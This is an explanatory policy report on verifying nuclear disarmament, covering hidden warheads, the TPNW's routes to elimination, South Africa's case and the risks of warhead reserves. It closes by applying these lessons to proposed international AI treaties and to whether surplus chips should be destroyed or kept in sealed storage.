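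Governments disagree about who should do the checking and who should pay for it. Mayhew and colleagues surveyed officials from three nuclear-weapon states and 14 others. The nuclear-weapon states mostly preferred to verify one another, while most of the others wanted the IAEA or a new international body to take charge, especially in the later stages. Two thirds of the states without nuclear weapons thought the disarming countries alone should pay, but all three nuclear-weapon states thought it was in the others' interest to contribute.

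### The warheads nobody declares

Custody, attribute tests and templates apply only to objects that the owner presents, so they cannot reveal a warhead that the owner has left off its list. The verification specialists Persbo and Bjorningstad consider it unlikely that any inspection process could confirm that a state had declared all its warheads, and they argue that some uncertainty has to be acceptable. In *On Creating the TPNW Verification System*, Shea ranks access to secret sites where warheads may be hidden among the hardest problems.

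*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) discusses how cryptography can offer some help with warhead lists. A state could hand over an encrypted register of its warheads and unlock entries one at a time as inspectors reached them. The state could not change the register afterwards without being detected, but encryption cannot show whether the register was complete to begin with.

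To find hidden warheads, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. A warhead is small enough to fit in a truck, and a large country has thousands of military buildings. Hege Schultz Heireng of Norway's radiation safety authority reported through NTI that one IPNDV exercise did not settle how inspectors should choose such sites or check warheads inside containers. Old production records could narrow the search, as they did in South Africa, but South Africa had built only a few bombs, and its government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

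Hidden warheads matter more as declared stockpiles shrink. If Russia concealed 100 warheads today, they would amount to about 2 percent of its stockpile, which is less than the difference between the two main American estimates of that stockpile. If Russia and the United States had each cut to 100 declared warheads, the same hidden stock would give Russia twice as many as the United States.

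## What does the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons require?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) requires its members to have no nuclear weapons, whether deployed or in storage. The treaty depends heavily on verification because hidden warheads would matter most when few other nuclear weapons remain, but its negotiators left most of the verification details for later. They adopted it on 7 July 2017 with the support of 122 states, and it entered into force in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

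Article 1 of the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT Briefing Book, 2026) commits each member never to "possess or stockpile" nuclear weapons. This ban covers spare warheads kept in case another type fails, as well as warheads on missiles. Article 16 prohibits reservations, so a state cannot exempt its reserve warheads when it joins.

### Two ways to join

Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can either eliminate its weapons before joining and have inspectors confirm this afterwards, or join first and destroy them under an agreed plan.

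| | Eliminate, then join | Join, then eliminate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons on joining | None | Off operational status immediately |
| Timetable for destruction | The state's own | Ten years at most, with a possible extension of up to five |
| Approval of the plan | Not needed | By the other members |
| Task for inspectors | Confirm a past elimination | Verify the elimination under the plan |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | In force within 18 months of joining | Talks start by the end of the plan; in force within 18 months of that start |

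The first route is for states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted. A state that disarmed earlier, as South Africa did, only has to declare that it once had weapons and eliminated them.

A state on the second route has 60 days to submit a plan for eliminating its entire weapons program. It negotiates the plan with a "competent international authority", which submits the negotiated plan to the next meeting of members for approval and also verifies the elimination. The treaty does not name the authority. If the members have not chosen one by the time they need it, the UN secretary-general must call a special meeting.

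The second route allows storage for a time. A state could move all its warheads into guarded bunkers on its first day as a member, and it might still have many of them several years later. Crews could put them back on missiles, as they could with any reserve, but the state would have to destroy these warheads by a fixed date.

Both routes require the state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that gives credible assurance that it is not diverting declared nuclear material from peaceful use and has no undeclared material or activities. Article 3 sets a weaker requirement for members that never had weapons. They must keep whatever safeguards they already have, or accept the IAEA's standard comprehensive agreement if they have none.

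A disarming state must also eliminate or irreversibly convert "all nuclear-weapons-related facilities". Article 4 does not define this phrase, and conversion can be hard to make permanent. At Savannah River, a factory meant to make reactor fuel is being converted to make plutonium pits for warheads. In a study funded by New Zealand, University of York researchers concluded that disarmament can be irreversible in a practical sense, if reversing it would take as much time, money and effort as possible. Most specialists outside the treaty hold a similar view.

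Article 4 does not explicitly require a state to dispose of its plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A former nuclear power could apparently keep both for peaceful use under safeguards.

### What the members have added

At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the members set a ten-year limit for destroying a state's weapons. They can add up to five years at a later meeting if the state has met unexpected difficulties and submits a revised plan. States that host another country's weapons have 90 days to remove them.

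A ten-year deadline would be hard to meet for the countries with the largest arsenals. To eliminate all 5,042 of its warheads, the United States would have to dismantle about 504 a year, or 336 with the full extension. A rate of 504 a year is roughly half the Pantex plant's pace in the mid-1990s, but seven times its pace in 2023.

The Vienna meeting also created a Scientific Advisory Group of up to 15 experts and an informal working group on Article 4. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) reports that members renewed the working group's mandate in 2023. The advisory group's remit is wider than verification. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt, 2025) describes a paper for the 2025 meeting that also covered the state of the world's arsenals and the human consequences of nuclear war.

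At that meeting, in New York in March 2025, Malaysia and New Zealand reported on the working group's progress. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, they presented a method developed by experts at Princeton University and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. It concentrates on plutonium and highly enriched uranium instead of warheads:

1. The state declares how much of this material it has and moves all of it, including the material inside warheads, into a closed area that the IAEA monitors.
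2. Inspectors search the rest of the weapons complex to confirm that no warheads or weapons material remain there.
3. The state dismantles its weapons inside the closed area, to an agreed timetable.
4. Inspectors measure the material as the state dilutes and disposes of it, and compare the running total with the original declaration.

This method spares inspectors from having to confirm that an object is a real warhead without seeing its design. A fake warhead would gain the state nothing, because inspectors count the material that leaves the closed area. But the method works only for a state that is giving up its whole arsenal. If the state kept a reserve, some material would stay inside indefinitely, and inspectors could never complete their accounting. They would also have to find any undeclared material hidden elsewhere.

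Two months before their first review conference, the treaty's members had still not settled which body should verify disarmament or what techniques it should use, according to *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (川崎, 2026), a newsletter by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki. Austria wanted the IAEA more closely involved and hoped the conference would make the organization behind the nuclear test ban responsible for verifying the TPNW's own ban on testing.

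The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa as president, according to ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference*. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. The declaration condemned "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The last three NPT conferences ended without agreement.

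The best-reported decisions concern victims of nuclear weapons. According to Shimbun Akahata (2026), the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, members set up a committee to prepare a trust fund for victims and scheduled their next meeting for late 2028, with Indonesia presiding. 川崎 lists verification among the areas where the conference made progress. None of these accounts mentions members choosing an authority.

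### How South Africa disarmed

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six fairly simple bombs and had begun a seventh. The state arms company, Armscor, assembled them near Pretoria using highly enriched uranium from a single pilot plant at Valindaba. President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the program in February 1990, and the plant closed the same month.

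Technicians then took the bombs apart, melted down and recast the uranium, and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. They destroyed the bombs' other sensitive parts and most of the design documents, and cleaned out the buildings. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. Its safeguards agreement took effect in September, days after the last uranium went back to the corporation, and IAEA inspectors arrived in November. The government did not publicly admit to the bombs until March 1993, when de Klerk told parliament about them.

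At first, the inspectors were checking a stock of uranium rather than a disarmed weapons program. They used the Valindaba plant's operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. The amounts of uranium-235 entering and leaving the plant did not seem to match, so some bomb material might have been missing. After studying the records and the plant's leftover uranium more closely, the IAEA judged that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

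After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added weapons specialists to its team. They visited the former weapons buildings, interviewed people who had worked on the program, and examined the surviving records of how Armscor had built and dismantled the bombs. They used records to trace the uranium from the enrichment plant to Armscor and back, and checked what had happened to the specialized equipment. In the Kalahari Desert, they supervised the filling of two deep shafts that South Africa had drilled in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

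In September 1993 the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that South Africa's declared stock was incomplete or that any part of its weapons program had survived. The available evidence could not completely rule out a hidden cache, but South Africa offered the agency access to any site connected with the old program, so inspectors could return if new doubts arose.

South Africa kept the uranium under safeguards and used some of it to make medical isotopes. Its disarmament was therefore not fully irreversible. A later government could have expelled the inspectors and made the remaining uranium into bombs again, though it would have needed new parts and a place to assemble them.

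### Would the same approach work for thousands of warheads?

At the 2025 meeting, Austria cited South Africa as experience relevant to the first of the treaty's two routes. The case shows that inspectors can reconstruct a small weapons program largely from its material accounts, which is encouraging for the Princeton and UNIDIR method. But the inspectors never had a warhead to examine, so the case provides no evidence about how to authenticate one.

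Larger stocks make accounting errors much more serious. An error of 1 percent in six bombs' worth of uranium amounts to far less than one bomb's worth. But the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 metric tons of surplus plutonium, and 1 percent of that is 340 kilograms, enough for about 85 warheads. Their total stocks are larger still and come from many plants that operated for decades. Inspectors would have far more records to reconcile, and some of those records have probably been lost.

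South Africa's government also wanted to end the country's isolation, so it had a strong reason to convince the inspectors. It faced no nuclear-armed rival that could exploit a mistake. But it made the inspectors' work harder by destroying so many documents before they came. The second route should avoid much of this trouble, because inspectors could start work while the weapons still existed.

### Objections and replies

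Critics often complain that the TPNW requires verified elimination without establishing how or by whom it will be verified. Malaysia and New Zealand replied in 2025 that this flexibility is useful because the right procedures depend on the size and complexity of each program. They expected the work to take many years, but said all the experts they had consulted thought verification was feasible.

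Their reply is reasonable while no nuclear-armed state is close to joining. Detailed rules for the United Kingdom, which has a few hundred warheads, might not suit Russia. But a government seriously considering the treaty would want to know who would inspect its most secret sites before committing to submit a plan within 60 days. It would also notice that under Article 9 it should pay for verification, a cost that officials from nuclear-weapon states have said others should share.

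New Zealand's representative also argued that Cold War standards of verification are too strict for this treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and still valued their weapons, so each needed to be able to catch small violations. A state that joined the TPNW would have decided that its weapons were worthless or harmful, and would want to prove that they were gone. This describes South Africa well, but the argument is weaker for a process that could last 15 years, because a new government might reverse the decision in that time. Neighbors that had also disarmed would want protection against such a reversal.

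Critics also point to Article 17, which lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Such clauses are normal in arms treaties, and this one is stricter than most. Withdrawal takes 12 months, compared with six under START I and three under the Moscow Treaty. If the state is in an armed conflict when the 12 months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. These limits would give little protection early in disarmament, when a withdrawing state would still have most of its warheads. A state that had already destroyed its warheads and converted its factories would not regain a weapon by withdrawing.

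The hardest objection to answer is that no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and France said in 2017 that they did not intend ever to join. By December 2026, 101 states, none of which had nuclear warheads, had signed, ratified or acceded to it.

Supporters see the treaty as a way to change opinion first and arsenals later. In 2022 its members described their aim as "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons", by analogy with the bans on chemical and biological weapons. There is little sign so far that this has influenced the nuclear powers. The members acknowledged in 2025 that there had been no meaningful reductions since their previous meeting, and no state has used either of the routes in Article 4.

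## Do reserves make deeper cuts possible, or invite a race to rearm?

No nuclear-armed state has accepted the TPNW's ban on stockpiling. The United States and Russia have cut their strategic forces deeply, but have always kept warheads in storage. Supporters of reserves think the insurance they provide makes leaders and legislatures willing to cut. Critics think reserves give a rival a reason to keep more weapons and could set off a race to redeploy stored warheads. Both may be right, because a reserve that adds modestly to a large deployed force can make a small one several times larger.

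### The price of agreement

A leader who gives up weapons risks the country needing them again. A reserve makes that mistake less serious because the state can redeploy stored warheads instead of building new ones, which the United States can currently do only in tiny numbers. A reserve also helps treaties win legislative approval. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds majority, so a treaty's fate often depends on the more doubtful senators.

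Rodgers and Williams (2023) argue in *The Irreversibility Paradox* that states want a rival's cuts to last but also want to be free to respond if the world becomes more dangerous. The provisions that persuade them to agree therefore make the cuts less permanent. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman earlier found a similar problem with inspections. Inspectors who see enough of a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

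The most common of these provisions is the withdrawal clause. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on one in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty because he feared the Soviet advantage in tanks. The insurance for New START included a pledge of money to modernize the weapons plants. Boyd recounts that Republicans in Congress obtained the pledge in exchange for ratification, possibly to attach a high price to future cuts. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26.

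Rodgers and Williams conclude that flexible agreements last longer, but their six cases point in both directions. The plutonium disposition agreement, which aimed to be very hard to reverse, collapsed. So did the 2015 nuclear deal, which let Iran keep enriching uranium and which the United States left after three years. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and lasted about 31 years, twice as long as New START. They count only the Biological Weapons Convention as still in force and working fairly well. It has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a large weapons program in violation of it. Nearly all arms treaties contain much the same withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some outlast others.

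The INF Treaty also shows that a treaty can allow withdrawal without allowing a reserve of the banned missiles. Either country could leave, but it would then have had to build new ones. A senator who wants a way out of a treaty therefore does not necessarily need the banned weapons kept in storage.

The halt to American nuclear testing in the early 1990s is closer to a reserve, because the government kept the means to start again. In 2014 Boyd estimated that resuming testing would take two to three years. That option gave supporters of the halt an answer to anyone who feared that an untested warhead might fail. It was also fairly unthreatening to rivals, since they could expect long notice and a test adds no warheads to the force.

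Flexibility also has a diplomatic drawback. Rodgers and Williams acknowledge that other NPT members may not see easily reversed cuts as real progress on disarmament, or as what the researcher Nick Ritchie calls a deep devaluing of nuclear weapons.

### Why a reserve matters more beside a smaller force

A rival cannot know what the owner will do with stored warheads, so its planners have to allow for them. If a state has D deployed warheads and R in reserve, and enough room on its missiles and bombers, its deployed force can grow by a factor of (D + R) ÷ D.

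| Deployed | Reserve | Force after loading | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 1,900 | 3,450 | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2.9 times |
| 500 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 4.8 times |
| 500 | 600 | 1,100 | 2.2 times |

The United States now has about 1,900 warheads in reserve. If it cut its deployed force to 500 and kept that reserve, it could expand the force to almost five times its size. To keep the growth factor at 2.2, it would also have to cut the reserve to about 600.

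The first three rows all add the same 1,900 warheads, so whether the ratio matters depends on what the warheads are for. If a state wants only to threaten retaliation, a few hundred that survive an attack may be enough, and 1,900 more change little. They matter much more if the state hopes to destroy its rival's weapons before they are launched. If the rival has cut its force to 500 warheads on 250 launchers, an attacker that assigns two warheads to each launcher needs 500. That would use up a force of 500, but an attacker with 2,400 would have 1,900 left to threaten the rival's cities.

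American strategists disagree about whether this kind of damage limitation is possible. Acton and Panda describe one school that considers it hopeless against Russia or China and therefore thinks extra warheads bring no real power. By that reasoning, a reserve is neither very dangerous nor very useful. But a Russian planner could hardly rely on that view, because American war plans include strikes on Russian nuclear forces.

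The growth factor would be lower if launchers had too few empty places for the reserve warheads. If the force of 500 warheads had launcher space for only 800, it could grow to no more than 1.6 times its size. A treaty that cut launchers would therefore limit how many reserve warheads could be deployed, without requiring inspections of warhead bunkers.

### When one side reloads faster

Two states with equal reserves can become unequal while they reload. Suppose states A and B each have 1,900 warheads in storage, and A starts loading 100 a month, finishing in 19 months. The table shows how far ahead A gets, depending on how B responds. The ratios compare A's force with B's when the imbalance is greatest.

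| B's response | A's largest lead | Ratio if each began with 1,550 | Ratio if each began with 500 | B catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed, starts at once | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | Always level |
| Same speed, starts three months late | 300 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Month 22 |
| Half the speed, starts at once | 950 | 1.4 | 1.7 | Month 38 |
| Half the speed, starts three months late | 1,100 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Month 41 |

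A's advantage is always temporary, because both states end with the same number of warheads. But if B loads at half A's speed, it spends more than three years behind. A might try to extract concessions in that time, and B, knowing this, would have a reason to start loading first.

If each state began with 1,550 warheads, a three-month delay in noticing A's buildup barely matters, but if each began with 500, the delay lets A build a force 60 percent larger than B's. Early detection therefore matters more as deployed forces shrink. For the United States and Russia, late detection is probably a more realistic worry than unequal loading speed, since they would need about the same time to load each kind of weapon but no longer inspect each other's bases.

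A smaller reserve also limits A's lead. If both states start loading at the same time, A's largest lead equals the reserve multiplied by one minus B's loading speed as a fraction of A's. With a reserve of 1,900 warheads and B loading half as fast as A, the largest lead is 1,900 × (1 − 0.5), or 950 warheads. With a reserve of 600, it would be 300.

### Deterrence by the ability to rearm

The most developed theories concern the extreme case, in which nobody has any warheads and security depends on the ability to make them again. The journalist Jonathan Schell proposed this arrangement, which he called weaponless deterrence, in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. States would eliminate their weapons but keep fissile material, trained workers and factories ready to produce new ones within weeks. A state tempted to cheat would expect its rivals to rearm before it gained anything. In Schell's phrase,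 "factory would deter factory". Michael Mazarr took up the idea in a 1995 article under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals". *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (Ford, 2010) calls it "countervailing reconstitution" and examines whether it could make reductions easier.

Perkovich and Acton assess these proposals in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008). They distinguish a virtual arsenal, which a state could turn into real weapons within weeks, from a "surge capability", which would take months. A virtual arsenal might deter cheating and persuade allies of the former nuclear powers that they don't need their own bombs. A surge capability is less certain to reassure those allies.

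But short preparation times are dangerous in a crisis. A government might begin to rearm merely to show resolve, and its adversary, or the adversary's protector, might then race to catch up. The British defense expert Michael Quinlan concluded that a few small, real arsenals would be more stable than a world with only virtual ones.

Perkovich and Acton also find a contradiction in Schell's plan. It works only if no state can destroy another's weapons complex, so he suggested dispersing the factories once rearmament began. But he also wanted inspectors to check that the factories were idle, which would reveal their locations. An enemy could then destroy them first, perhaps with conventional weapons.

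The economist Thomas Schelling was much more pessimistic. In 1976 he argued that "having the bomb" should mean having a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and how soon. By that definition, a stored warhead and a factory for making one differ only in how soon they provide a weapon. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, predicted that after abolition a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and lists of one another's facilities to attack. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," in which the first state to make a few bombs could use them on its rivals' factories, or threaten to do so unless the rivals stopped work.

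He also considered that former nuclear powers might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament. They might even agree to rearm together, up to a small arsenal each, using the inspection system set up for disarmament. He gave these gentler outcomes much less weight. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that governments would weigh the costs of striking first and could resist the urge to do so.

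Schell did not think rearmament could be ruled out either. In *The Power of Abolition*, a response to Perkovich and Acton, he wrote that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. He thought the underlying ability to make weapons would never entirely disappear. Perkovich and Acton are slightly more hopeful about this. They cite research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who found that machinists learn to make weapon parts partly by working beside experienced colleagues. If a generation retired without training successors, a state would have to rediscover some of those skills.

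These writers' arguments suggest three conditions for stability. Each side must be able to rearm about as fast as the other, neither must be able to destroy the other's means of rearming, and each must notice early if the other begins. Schell hoped dispersal would meet the second condition, but Schelling doubted that states would wait to find out whether it did. Perkovich and Acton wanted governments to model the problem together, including which abilities they could tolerate in each other.

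Today's reserves are a milder problem because both countries have submarines at sea. Even if the United States loaded 1,900 warheads unnoticed, Russia could still retaliate, so neither side would have to strike first to avoid being disarmed. Boyd likewise notes that moving from zero weapons to a few would matter far more than adding to a large arsenal. Schelling's fears would apply to reserves only if deployed forces shrank so far that few warheads might survive an attack. That point depends on submarines, missile defenses and how much retaliation a government thinks it needs.

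### Did reserves help or hinder past cuts?

A large reserve did not stop the United States from cutting its stockpile, which has fallen by almost two thirds since 2003. Reserves shrank too. The number of warheads other than deployed strategic ones fell from at least 2,680 in 2012 to about 2,030 in 2026, though the decline has nearly stopped in recent years.

It is harder to show that the reserve caused any of these cuts. Perkovich and Acton judge that the United States was willing to reduce partly because it assumed it could reverse the cuts. In the Moscow Treaty talks, the Bush administration insisted on storing warheads. This fits their view and shows that Washington wanted a reserve, but it does not prove that Washington would have kept more warheads on missiles without one.

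The shrinking of the reserve also counts against the insurance argument. Officials had said that large cuts in stored warheads depended on having working factories, yet the stockpile more than halved between 2003 and 2012 without them. A simpler explanation for both the deployed cuts and the smaller reserve is that relations with Russia had improved and the United States needed fewer weapons. Pavel Podvig made a similar point to Rodgers and Williams about plutonium, arguing that agreements to limit it succeeded because neither country needed to produce more.

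The parallel cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev announced in 1991 offer some support for flexibility. They came quickly, with little debate in Washington, partly because they were not legally binding. Russia observed them for many years, but by 2023 the State Department considered Russia's forces inconsistent with its pledges.

No treaty has clearly failed because of a reserve. The Duma's complaint that the United States could put stored warheads back on its missiles helped delay START II, but a dispute over missile defense ended the treaty, and Russia signed the next two treaties despite the same complaint. When President Obama proposed a limit of 1,000 to 1,100 deployed warheads in 2013, Moscow showed little interest. Pifer (2016), in *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control*, attributes the lack of progress mainly to Russia's concern about missile defenses and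 precise conventional weapons, and to bad relations generally.

The critics may still be right about deeper cuts. The growth calculation suggests that a reserve should cause the most trouble when deployed forces are small, and no US-Russian treaty has set a limit below 1,550 deployed warheads. The record shows that a large reserve is compatible with moderate cuts, but not what would happen if the limit were 500.

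### Factories instead of warheads

The United States could shrink its reserve by relying on factories that could replace it, as several administrations have promised to do. Making new warheads would be slower than using stored ones. At the legal target of 80 plutonium pits a year, making enough for 1,900 warheads would take almost 24 years.

Boyd thinks the exchange would be a mistake because international relations can change faster than factories can respond. Germany and the Soviet Union, for example, went from dividing Poland to full-scale war in about 20 months. The government would also have to start production while the threat was still ambiguous, and responding to a false alarm could provoke the hostility the government feared. A few large plants at known locations would be easy targets. Burying them would be expensive, and inspectors would still need access. Allies might also have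 less faith in warheads that did not yet exist.

His strongest point is that a rival could reasonably see a fast new warhead factory as preparation for a build-up, since fear of rapid rearmament is one of the main obstacles to disarmament. Russia might demand to inspect the factory, which the American weapons laboratories would dislike.

Some of Boyd's objections are in tension with each other, however. If the plants are too slow to affect a crisis, they are also unlikely to start a sudden race, and he accepts that a response might take years. That slowness could be an advantage in a geopolitical hedge, but it is a serious weakness in a technical one, because a faulty type of warhead would leave a gap in the force until the plants caught up. The exchange would also favor Russia at first, since its factories already work.

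### Limits on every warhead

Pifer recommended a treaty that covers all nuclear warheads, including stored and short-range ones. Each side could have 2,000 to 2,500 in total, of which no more than 1,000 could be deployed strategic warheads. Under those limits, a deployed force of 1,000 could grow to at most 2.5 times its size, compared with 2.9 times if a reserve of 1,900 stayed outside the treaty.

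A combined limit would let the two countries trade the American lead in stored strategic warheads against the Russian lead in short-range ones. Excluding deployed strategic weapons and retired warheads, the Nuclear Notebook estimates that the United States has about 2,030 warheads and Russia about 2,600, a fairly manageable difference to negotiate over.

Pifer himself thought the proposal ambitious, given Russia's position. He suggested that negotiators could instead continue New START's limits and separately cap reserve and short-range warheads, or begin by exchanging information about them. The main difficulty with any of these limits is that a state could leave warheads off its list.

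### Storage with a built-in delay

Negotiators could also let each side keep its reserve but make it slower to use. A treaty could require each side to store the warheads far from missile and bomber bases, under seals that inspectors check, and without tritium and other short-lived parts. Boyd cites an earlier Pentagon handbook under which some hedge warheads needed 6 to 24 months to become ready and others needed 24 to 60. If a treaty kept the whole reserve in the slower group, a rival that noticed the first broken seal would have about two years to respond, so a three-month delay in detection would be much less serious.

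Schelling objected to "strategic escrow", in which states would store warheads under international supervision away from their missiles. An enemy could attack the missile, the warhead or the road between them, and inspections would prevent the owner from keeping the storage site secret. This is a powerful argument against separating all warheads from their missiles, but a weaker one against monitoring a reserve, because a state with submarines at sea can retaliate without its stored warheads.

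The more practical objections are that neither country has ever opened its warhead reserves to such monitoring, and that an owner could expel the inspectors. The delay would also defeat part of the reserve's purpose. A year or two of preparation would probably be acceptable for a technical hedge in many cases, but not to a government that wants to respond quickly to a Russian build-up.

In 1994 the analyst Roger Speed made the more radical proposal that states eventually hand their last weapons to an international force, which would use them only against a country that had hidden or built its own. Perkovich and Acton doubt that any nuclear power would give up control, except in a world so peaceful that it no longer needed the insurance.

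### Equal reserves

The United States and Russia could agree to keep the same number of spare strategic warheads. Russia has about 810, by the Notebook's estimates. If the United States cut its reserve to that level, deploying the spares could increase its deployed strategic force by about 49 percent and Russia's by 45 percent. This would address much of Russia's old complaint about return potential and leave both countries with some spares in case one type of warhead proved faulty.

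To reach that number, the United States would have to give up more than 1,000 stored warheads while Russia gave up none. Russia could also replenish its reserve from working factories. Washington would probably want a larger allowance because of China, and Russia could then claim the same allowance. China would also object, since a reserve of 810 warheads would exceed its entire stockpile of about 620.

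## Should states under an AI treaty keep stored chips as insurance?

When the United States and Russia began to limit their arsenals, each had far more warheads than the new limits allowed. States that agreed to restrict AI would start in a similar position, with millions of chips in data centers and too little permitted work for all of them. They could destroy the surplus, seal it in monitored storage, or let its owners run it for limited purposes. A government that feared the treaty might collapse would have reason to prefer storage.

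### Why proposed treaties focus on chips

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical settings through an enormous amount of calculation, which takes thousands of specialized chips for the most capable models. MIRI's *Summary*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, explains that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. It therefore proposes controlling the hardware, which depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC needs. In this respect, chips are more like plutonium than warheads, because they are the hardest ingredient to make.

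### What the proposals would do with surplus chips

MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed treaty text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to move all such groups into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor.

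The draft does not require states to destroy working chips, and owners could keep using them for permitted work, such as running existing models. But surplus chips, and even broken ones, would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified that they were destroyed. A chip would therefore still count after its owner unplugged it, whereas New START counted only deployed warheads.

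The treaty's nearest equivalent to a sealed reserve is in Article VII. If inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Article VI lets the treaty's governing council cap production of new chips, so that states cannot build up a stockpile and then leave.

A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during those months it would have to send all its covered chips and chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the council approved, or make them permanently unusable. If it went on to do dangerous work, other states could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, has almost identical clauses but puts an international agency in charge.

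Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simpler arrangement in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reached an agreed level of capability. He accepts that a well-run comprehensive treaty would be better, because the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary business. But it is much easier to verify that a chip has been destroyed than to verify what a working chip is computing.

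A newer proposal would let the stock of chips grow. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a US-Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were in facilities open to its auditors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the accumulated chips could fuel a much faster race than would otherwise have happened.

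Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centers would be in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one side caught the other cheating, it would cut off the messages and destroy the other's data centers. This is the opposite of insurance, because both countries could lose most of their chips if the treaty collapsed.

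| Choice | What inspectors must check | What the owner keeps | How the owner could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | That the chips are beyond repair | Nothing | Make or buy new chips |
| Sealed storage | That the chips are present and switched off | An idle reserve | Break the seals |
| Limited use | What the chips are calculating | Income and a working stock | Switch to forbidden work |

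Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have taken a public position on what should happen to surplus chips. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected even a pause in AI development, saying China would not join it. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports his remarks and makes five suggestions for talks with China, none of which concerns chip stocks. Later that month the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

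### The chips nobody counted

Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's total number of chips to within 5 percent. He expects ordinary business records to help, because countries will have had little reason to hide chips until late in the race. One reader doubted such precision, noting that two estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's 2025 output differed by 50 percent. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports a wider range for a single year's capacity, from 200,000 chips in internal US government assessments to 700,000 or more in other projections.

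The same reader explained why a small counting error matters when a treaty requires a deep cut. Suppose a country has 100 chips, inspectors know about 95 of them, and the treaty requires it to destroy 90 percent. The country destroys 85.5 of the known chips and openly keeps 9.5. It also still has the 5 that inspectors missed, so it has 14.5 chips left, 45 percent more than the 10 the negotiators intended.

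The error grows with the depth of the cut. After a 50 percent cut, the same five chips would put the country only 5 percent over its intended level. After a 99 percent cut, they would put it at almost six times that level. If a rival instead overestimates, believing that an honest country has 105 chips when it has 100, the rival will accuse it of hiding five that do not exist.

A sealed reserve changes how much advantage a country gets from hiding chips. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 chips, and A hides five while B hides none. Each may run 10 percent of the chips it declares. The table shows A's usable computing power as a multiple of B's.

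| What happens to the surplus | While the seals hold | If only A breaks them | If both break them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side destroys all of it | 1.45 | No reserve | No reserve |
| Each side seals 20 chips and destroys the rest | 1.45 | 3.45 | 1.15 |
| Each side seals all of it | 1.45 | 10 | 1.0 |

If both countries restart their reserves together, A gains less from cheating than if they had destroyed the surplus. But if A restarts first, the reserve gives it a far bigger lead than the hidden chips do. Sealing chips therefore makes an accurate count less important and early warning more important.

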